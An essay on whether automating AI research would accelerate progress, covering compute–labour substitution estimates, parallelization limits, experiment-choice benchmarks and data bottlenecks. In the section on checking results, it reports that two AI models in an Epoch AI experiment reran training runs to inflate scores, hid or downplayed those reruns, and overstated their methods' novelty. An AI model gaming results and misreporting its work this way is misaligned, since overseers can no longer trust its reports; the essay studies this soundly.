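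Another reply is that AI research can make progress by several routes. A company could rely on small experiments, design its experiments better, improve the software around its models or use its models to generate training data. If a shortage of compute blocks one route, the company can switch to another, so σ for the whole research programme may be higher than σ for any single route. Switching works as long as at least one route that needs little compute keeps producing improvements.

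Davidson also objects that this extrapolates too far. Economists typically estimate σ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while AI might multiply research labour by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 0.7, but it applies equally to any higher estimate taken from ordinary industries.

After these adjustments, Davidson thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. Compute and labour would then still be complements, so the dispute with the sceptics is mostly about how strong the complementarity is. Both sides' estimates are well below Whitfill and Wu's 2.58.

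### A company with slow researchers

Ryan Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question with a thought experiment about three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, but they differ greatly in labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
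| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading company gets by hiring fast | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's staff think at one-fiftieth the speed of NormalCorp's.

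Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is just as large in speed and larger in staff numbers, so Greenblatt infers that it should also multiply progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects slower researchers to greatly reduce a company's progress, but faster ones to make little difference, has to explain the asymmetry.

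Complementarity is one possible explanation. Greenblatt gives the example of wheat grown with land and water. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would get far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. This asymmetry can be large in the additive form. If labour and compute start in balance, cutting labour 50-fold reduces output about 25-fold, while raising it 50-fold does not quite double output. Under Cobb–Douglas, either step changes output by a factor of about seven. Someone who believes SlowCorp would do badly can therefore infer little about AutomatedCorp without already having a view on σ.

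Greenblatt doubts that companies are at a special point of balance between compute and labour. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, and progress continued throughout. AI companies also can't hire people who think 50 times faster, whatever salary they offer, so they have never been able to balance that kind of labour against compute.

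One commenter on the post replied that this history does not address the bottleneck view's main claim, because the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow ten-million-fold. The commenter argued that the extra compute might well have stopped helping if researchers had never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. Training on roughly a thousandth of the compute would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but it could then run many experiments close to full scale. The commenter was not convinced that research on small models would have led to methods such as reasoning models, since very small models may be too weak to show whether such methods work.

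Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think as slowly as SlowCorp's staff. To them, an ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might wrongly conclude that such fast researchers would add little. Humans could be making the same mistake. But human companies have some evidence about their own balance of labour and compute, because they spend heavily on both researchers and chips. SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips per employee, would have almost no use for another chip. Real companies are evidently much closer to balance, where complementarity makes the gain from adding labour much smaller than the loss from removing it. The thought experiment can expose inconsistent assumptions, but it can't measure σ because its tenfold figure is a guess about an imaginary company.

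### What spending reveals

A company's budget gives some information about how much each input limits its research. If a company spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on research staff, one per cent more compute would cost $0.6 million and one per cent more staff would cost $0.4 million. If the company is getting its research at the lowest cost, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of extra research, because otherwise the company could gain by moving money from one to the other. One per cent more compute must therefore add 1.5 times as much research as one per cent more staff. If one per cent more of both adds one per cent to research effort, the elasticities are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for staff, the same as their shares of spending.

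Ho and Whitfill use this argument to estimate the elasticity for compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share is 59%. When they count only research staff, add pay in company shares and include more kinds of research costs, the share rises to about 75%. They settle on two thirds, leaving one third for labour. Labour's share of ordinary research and development is about 70%, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its exponent on that figure. AI research therefore seems to depend much more on capital than most research does.

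Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. This corresponds to a constant elasticity of one half for progress with respect to labour. With an elasticity of one third, it would take eight times the labour. The one third is uncertain. If nearly everything in Epoch AI's $5 billion figure apart from final training runs counts as research compute, compute's share would be about 87% when measured against salaries alone, leaving about 13% for labour.

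Companies do not always minimise costs, because good researchers are hard to find quickly and managers may misjudge what an extra chip is worth. Cunningham and colleagues note that spending still shows what a company believes about the value of its inputs. This is useful evidence, since managers see internal results that outsiders don't, but it is weaker than a direct measurement of that value.

A more serious problem with inferring limitation from a budget is that a company that spends optimally will look co-limited whichever model is true. Suppose that testing an idea always takes $60 of compute and $40 of labour, and that neither can replace the other. A well-run company buys them in those proportions, so neither sits idle. Compute and labour then make up 0.6 and 0.4 of its spending, and an economist who treats these shares as elasticities would conclude that both inputs are limiting.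 But adding one per cent of either input alone would achieve nothing. The usual derivation assumes that output responds smoothly to small changes, whereas under the minimum rule a balanced company loses output if it gives up some of either input and gains none if it gets more of just one.

Changes in spending can be more informative than a single year's budget. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for OpenAI's own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but the announcement doesn't give its level, so it could now be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to most of the total.

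A chip that runs a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time. If experiments were OpenAI's only bottleneck and coding didn't ease it, the company would gain nothing by moving chips from experiments to coding. The shift therefore suggests that its managers consider research labour a limiting input. It could also mean that agents save compute, for example by making training code run faster or catching bugs before an expensive run. Compute could still be very scarce in that case, but σ would be above zero, because labour would replace some of the chips OpenAI would otherwise need.

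Neither reading gives a value for σ. The agents may mostly replace human coding, which would show that AI labour substitutes for human labour but not that it substitutes for experiments. They have also become much more capable, so OpenAI might have increased the agents' share of compute at almost any value of σ. According to the announcement, adoption figures do not measure research progress. To estimate the elasticity of research with respect to the number of AI researchers, economists would need to know what share of all research spending goes to running those AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share.

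### Testing it inside a company

An AI company could use a factorial addition experiment to test more directly whether compute and research labour can replace each other. It would randomly assign teams to receive extra compute, extra research labour, both or neither. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise research labour, which makes all four arms possible. The company could then measure how much each team's ideas improve algorithmic efficiency in a larger training run.

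The size of the increase in labour matters a great deal. The next table uses a CES function with equal weights to show the output of a team whose labour rises while its compute stays fixed. The team starts in balance with an output of 1.

| σ | Labour doubled | Labour multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum rule) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 (within Davidson's range) | 1.40 | 7.5 |
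| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.47 | 35 |

Doubling labour would show whether σ is close to zero, but it could hardly distinguish 0.7 from 2.58. The gains would be 38% and 47%, and research output varies so much between teams that a company would need a very large number of teams to detect the difference. A much larger increase in labour would distinguish the two values easily. No company can give a team a hundred times as many people, but a company might be able to provide a hundred times as much AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute. The AI agents would need their own chips. Otherwise, they would use up the team's experiment compute, and the test would change both inputs at once.

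A balanced company that follows the minimum rule would gain only if both inputs increased together, as in simultaneous co-limitation. Small cuts to one input would help to show whether the company follows this rule. If a balanced team loses 10% of its compute, its output falls by 10% under the minimum rule. Under a smooth equation, if compute makes up 60% of spending, the elasticity of output with respect to compute would be 0.6, so output would fall by only about 6%.

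The company's average could also look co-limited even if each team has a single bottleneck. Moving each team through all four arms in turn would show whether the same team gains from both inputs. But discoveries from one period would help the team in the next, and short periods would tend to make the estimate of σ too low.

The cheapest method is the survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose. Managers know what limits their own teams, and one who expects a real gain from more of either input alone is describing a team that does not follow the minimum rule. But managers have an incentive to ask for more of everything, and few have worked with a hundred times as much labour. Their answers would be most useful for finding out what limits research today.

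Outsiders can run some of these tests on small models, but Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Very few organisations have that much, and most of them are the companies whose research is being studied.

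## Checking the limits on experimentation

Estimates of σ between compute and labour treat experimentation as something a company gets by buying chips. But a team that doubles its chips may not learn twice as fast. It still has to choose which experiments to run, wait for them to finish, stop its people and AI agents from repeating each other's work, and check whether promising results are real. Any of these can slow research while chips sit unused.

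### The steps that stay slow

Suppose a team takes ten days to test one idea and decide what to do next. AI systems first make the coding ten times faster, and later do the same for interpreting results and choosing the next experiment. The training runs still take three days.

| Step | Days at first | Faster coding | Faster coding, interpreting and choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
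| Training runs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpreting and checking results | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Speed compared with the start | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

A tenfold speed-up in coding makes the team only 1.6 times as fast, and instant coding would make it 1.7 times as fast. Even if every step except the training runs were instant, the team would be at most 3.3 times as fast.

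This is the additive form with four steps instead of two, so the elasticity of the team's speed with respect to each step's speed is that step's share of the total time. At first the team is co-limited, since a small improvement to any step helps. By the last column, the training runs take up 81% of the time and are nearly a single bottleneck.

Most teams work on several ideas at once. While one model trains, the staff can write code for another, so the number of ideas the team tests in a month depends on how many staff and chips it has, not on how long each run takes. The length of a run still matters when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. If a discovery requires 20 such experiments and each includes a three-day run, it takes at least 60 days.

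Researchers can shorten runs by writing better code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an already trained model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that research labour can partly reduce running time, but it covered a single script and compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much AI helps in total.

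*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a ceiling for a similar problem, in which AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power for the AI systems, research capacity cannot exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the capacity of the human researchers working alone and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI systems can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times L under the minimum rule and 100 times L with σ = 0.5. At 99%, the ceilings are 100 and 10,000 times. The last few tasks matter enormously, and so does the question of whether extra work on other tasks can partly make up for them.

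### Working in parallel

A company can respond to slow experiments by running more of them at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models are wrong to assume this works at any scale. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds no new algorithm if it finds the same one as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

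Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. The proposed rule is

useful research input = min(raw research input, the input that parallelization technology can put to use)

Under the law of the minimum, a company that has 10,000 AI agents but can coordinate only 3,000 gains nothing from adding another 10,000, while better coordination helps immediately. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse that, because it might increase the number of researchers much faster than anyone improves the tools for coordinating them.

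The ceiling has two causes. The first is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Part of each training run has to wait for earlier computations, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run in the same way. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap and have to learn from one another's results.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI systems do all the research. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of algorithm quality takes twice as much useful research as the one before. Each doubling also quadruples raw research input, because the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips and each one is better. The outcome then depends on how much each doubling raises the ceiling.

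| How fast parallelization technology improves | Rise in the ceiling with each doubling | Time for a doubling, compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Fourfold or more | Half | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Faster than algorithms but slower than research input | Threefold | Two thirds | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Twofold | The same | No lasting acceleration |

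If the first doubling takes a year, any number of doublings can happen within two years in the first row and within three in the second, though no real process could continue like this forever. In the third row, there is one doubling a year indefinitely. Automation could still make that steady pace faster than today's, because AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without training or onboarding.

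The strict minimum probably limits output too severely, because some repeated work is useful. Rerunning an experiment shows how much its result varies by chance, and making several independent attempts at a hard problem makes it more likely that one succeeds. Output would then keep rising beyond the ceiling, but slowly. AI systems can also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, without any increase in their number. But Trammell points out that copies of one model share the same biases, so a large group of them may explore fewer directions than a smaller, more varied group. That lowers the ceiling today, although developers might raise it by training the copies differently.

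Hardly anyone has measured any of this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would measure how progress over a fixed period rises with the number of agents, at what point extra agents start to mostly duplicate work, and how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

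This would be a factorial addition experiment with four arms, in which groups get more agents, better tools, both, or neither. Under Trammell's rule, a group below its ceiling gains from more agents and a group above it gains from better tools, but no group should gain from both changes when each is made separately. Every agent would need its own compute for experiments, or a shortage of chips in the large groups would look like a failure of coordination.

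### Judgement in place of compute

A company can also get more out of its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much this helps on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

1. A human expert or an AI model acted as the researcher, describing experiments and interpreting the results without writing any code.
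2. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, coded each experiment, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported back.
3. The two repeated this until they had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.
4. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time different researchers needed to reach the same score on hidden test data.

They recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically needed about 17 hours of chip time to get as far as the best expert did in 40. If the same held for the team in the ten-day example, the training runs would shrink from 3 days to 1.3, and the fully accelerated team would work 5 times as fast as at the start, rather than 2.7 times. Better judgement can therefore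 ease the shortage of running time much more than buying more chips does.

As with the smarter researchers in Davidson's argument, this gain doesn't show that labour can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested replacement more directly, by keeping the model the same and making it think more between experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 became 1.38 times as efficient with compute as at its normal maximum effort, at a 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

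By their cost figures, this means spending roughly $140 more to save about 11 hours of time on one chip, which would cost less than $30 at the price they assume. For a single chip, this makes sense only if time matters more than money. For an experiment on a thousand chips, the same amount of thinking would pay for itself many times over if it worked as well there. So how well thinking replaces compute may depend on the size of the experiment.

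A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run any experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier ones, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows, so researchers still learn a lot from running the experiment. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

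The tasks favour AI in some ways. Each has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never attempted the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people in those conditions. The tasks also leave out choosing which problem to work on.

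Since December 2025, the best models' compute efficiency in reaching an expert's score has doubled about every three months. Their progress beyond that score is much slower, with the quality of their final results doubling only every 14.6 months and showing no sign of speeding up.

### When the task requires a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new method for the later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time (75 times the TasteVal budget) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

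Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but either way Sol seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Compute does not appear to have been the limiting input here, since both models spent some of it rerunning nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Good ideas were scarce, but Fable 5 also seems to have lacked skill in execution. It still did not match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the human paper, a test that came close to adding one input and holding the rest fixed.

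The comparison is biased against the models in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded and didn't count the many human ideas that fail. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same problem, chips and time and measure how often they found anything comparable. Epoch AI also used only one method, and another might have been easier or harder to rediscover.

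These results don't contradict TasteVal, which rewards skilful use of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions and found none with a newly invented component. But the human experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a technique's structure. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in its own runs, though the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them.

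Two other benchmarks come closer to testing the choice of research problem. TASTE, from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The right answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time, while guessing would score 50%, so even experts often differ about which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work much better than its concrete approaches. Both benchmarks measure agreement with researchers, so a model would also lose points for having better ideas than theirs.

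### Finding out whether a result is real

Epoch AI also had a problem with the models' reports. Sol did not mention its reruns, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing, although transcripts show that both recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Both also presented existing methods as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the benefit of having AI do it.

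If a person must approve every result, running ten times as many experiments won't increase the number of trustworthy results unless the company also has more people to check them. But extra compute can replace some of this checking. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, a newer version of Fable 5, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Running each experiment three times would triple the compute, but would catch many false improvements without anyone reading the code.

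Deliberate cheating is also not inevitable. Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.0 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using an AI auditor whose findings they confirmed by hand. They had designed their instructions and tasks to prevent cheating, and each task took about 30 hours to design and build. An AI company can put in that much work for a problem it studies for months, but not easily for every new idea.

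### What companies and their researchers report

Automation inside OpenAI is uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

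Suppose a project needs a day of monitoring and a day of work on the code, and a person has to redo whatever the agents fail at. On average the person spends about 0.2 days on monitoring and 0.75 on the code, so the code takes up nearly four fifths of the remaining work. Further improvement in monitoring would save at most another 0.2 days, and less if the person also has to check the agents' successes.

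OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Its available compute had grown considerably since 2025, so we can't tell from the record whether agents or chips caused it. Running agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, the same money would rent about 380 chips around the clock. OpenAI probably pays less than list price for its own models, which would make the trade-off smaller.

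By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

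Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. AI's contribution may also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. But the October report is better evidence on acceleration, because it compares progress over time on a capability index, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is about what caused the gains.

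Interviews give a rough idea of which steps researchers expect to remain slow. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed a small group of AI researchers, who generally expected AI to take over coding and debugging first and planning research to be harder to automate. OpenAI's figures partly support this. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what its agents produced in August 2026, but the 25% success rate shows that some coding has also stayed difficult. OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one support team has stopped holding help sessions for lack of demand. People are more doubtful about fuller automation. When Anthropic asked 18 people whether three months of work on the software around Claude Mythos Preview would enable it to replace an entry-level researcher, four thought it would.

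These sources are good on what people now spend their time waiting for, but much weaker on limits that nobody has reached. A researcher who works with a few agents at a time has no experience of coordinating a million, and in 2024 few researchers had used agents for research.

### Where each model fits

Experimentation seems co-limited by judgement about which experiments to run and the compute to run them. A researcher with better judgement gets more from the same chips, but could still benefit from more of them. This applies mainly to problems with a clear measure of success. On Epoch AI's task, the models had plenty of compute but lacked ideas and skill in execution, so extra chips alone would probably have helped very little.

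Checking is the best candidate for a single bottleneck in the near future, because AI systems can already produce results faster than people can verify them. It limits progress most where success is hard to measure. Compute can replace much of the human checking where a company can repeat runs cheaply and score them automatically.

Running time is harder to classify. When each experiment depends on the one before, running time becomes a tighter limit as AI speeds up everything else, and beyond some point extra chips don't help. But researchers can reduce the time needed by writing faster code, choosing more informative experiments or using smaller models. Using smaller models works only if their results predict what will happen at full scale.

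Coordination is the only part for which someone has proposed an explicit minimum rule, but it also has the least evidence. OpenAI's heavy use of agents shows that its researchers can run several at once. Without a test like Trammell's, nobody can say whether the useful number of agents is in the hundreds or the millions, or how quickly better tools could raise it.

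## Checking data, algorithms and training compute

After testing an idea, a research team still needs data and training compute to turn it into a more capable model. The evidence is better for these inputs than for research labour, because developers can train hundreds of small models and vary one input at a time.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues did this on a large scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. The models learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each model they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted the formula

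loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by finite model size and by finite training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

This is the additive form again, with Y equal to one divided by the avoidable loss (the loss above E). The constants imply an elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens of about 0.75 to 0.78, which makes them complements, but the elasticity is well above the zero implied by the law of the minimum.

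Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the formula, its limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.163. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so we can work out how much more compute a developer would need to improve on Chinchilla with and without new data.

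| Cut in Chinchilla's avoidable loss | Compute needed if parameters and data grow equally | Compute needed if only parameters grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 20% | 4.4 times | 14 times |
| 30% | 11 times | 600 times |
| 40% | 30 times | Impossible |

Without new data, the developer can still make modest gains by building a bigger model. But the data penalty makes up two thirds of the avoidable loss, and adding parameters cannot remove it.

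The formula also shows how to split a fixed compute budget. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. One per cent more parameters would have lowered its loss by about 0.00018, and one per cent more data would have lowered it by about 0.00070. Either change costs one per cent more compute, so Gopher's developers could have gained by making the model smaller and training it for longer. The gains stop when one per cent more of either input lowers the loss by the same amount:

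αA/N^α = βB/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation. Chinchilla was a practical test of the idea. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

Parameters and training data are the clearest case of co-limitation in AI. Adding either one alone lowers the loss, which counts against a strict minimum rule. The averaging problem from ecology still applies to some extent, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. A model might be limited only by parameters on some kinds and only by data on others.

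The formula's constants are less reliable than its general shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, and rounding the constants had biased the formula's predictions. For Gopher's compute budget, for example, the rounded constants give a best model size of 32 billion parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit gave 40 billion and their other two methods gave roughly 70 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula agrees with those two methods, which recommend increasing parameters and data in about equal proportion.

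The formula is also a poor guide to models far outside the range that produced it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that its errors grow as the gap in compute widens. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace part of the problem to the plus sign between the penalties. If the penalties simply add, the benefit of more parameters cannot depend on the amount of data. Across 404 training runs, Videau and colleagues found that it does: raising both inputs together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k:

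loss = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own set of runs, this cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the other set only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

If the other constants stay the same, parameters and data are as easy to swap with the synergy as in the older formula. The power k changes how much the loss falls, but any two combinations of N and D that were equally good before are still equally good. The refitted constants matter more. At the scale of today's largest models, the two formulas differ by a factor of up to 100 on the best number of tokens per parameter.

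### Quantity, quality and coverage

The scaling law counts all tokens equally. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson separates three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of *quantity* means a developer has too little of the kind of data it already uses, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means the data covers a skill but demonstrates it badly. A shortage of *coverage* means the data leaves a skill out. For example, it may contain finished financial models but nothing about how an analyst builds one.

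Better data can easily be mistaken for better algorithms, because economists usually count any gain that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the label is probably a bit of a misnomer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have almost the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to larger and more carefully targeted training data.

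Millidge admits that this view rests on experience in the field and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute. This is a factorial addition experiment with better algorithms and better data as the two inputs.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained a model with each of the 49 combinations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data and newer recipes each helped on their own. At 10^19 operations, the newest data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

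Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. If they were independent by that measure, the newest recipe and data together would be worth 12 × 3.7, or about 44 times the compute. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The estimates are noisy, and each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, but a developer who already had the best data seems to have gained little more from the best recipe at this scale.

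At larger scales the balance probably shifts towards recipes. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little room for useless material, whereas a huge model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same web crawl, so developers cannot keep making gains from better selection indefinitely.

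### The argument that data will slow AI research

The sceptics interviewed for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, are mainly concerned with whether training data covers the skills that AI research requires. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, argues that people learn many of these skills on the job, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in their heads. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

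Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training AI systems. He says quality is currently in short supply. To teach a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, the company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. McIntyre warns that companies trying to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* adds that developers lack suitable data on projects that last for months, and an AI system would need such data to learn to carry out those projects reliably.

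Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, works well where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can write thousands of mathematics problems, solve them, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Sceptics argue that this fails for messy practical work, because a model that doesn't understand a workplace can't generate realistic data about it.

Spending suggests that data does limit progress today, though less than compute does. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. Some guesses put another 20% of their compute into generating data. If the companies spend their money efficiently, one per cent more data is worth appreciably less to them than one per cent more compute, but far more than nothing. (A strict bottleneck could produce the same budget, as with any other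 pair of inputs.)

Davidson agrees that a shortage of data could significantly delay when AI systems match human researchers. The dispute is mainly about what happens afterwards, in a software intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson gives a different answer for each kind of shortage.

Having too little data should matter least, because better software reaches the same capability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

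Quality is a bigger problem. So far, developers have improved data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations, and building tasks around software people have already written. These methods draw on existing human skill, so they become much less useful at what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Beyond that point, AI systems have to create examples better than any people can supply, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because people and AI systems can often set and check tasks they cannot do themselves.

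Gaps in training data become a problem when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models can work well with the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, because their training data includes millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that involve it. A new design has no such material. AI systems still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they might match human researchers on old methods but fall behind on their own inventions. They could write the missing tutorials and code, but that takes compute and time. Davidson calls this extra compute and time a "paradigm tax".

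Even so, Davidson would be surprised if these problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. More importantly, he argues that the problems would not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount.

### Is the handicap the same at every step?

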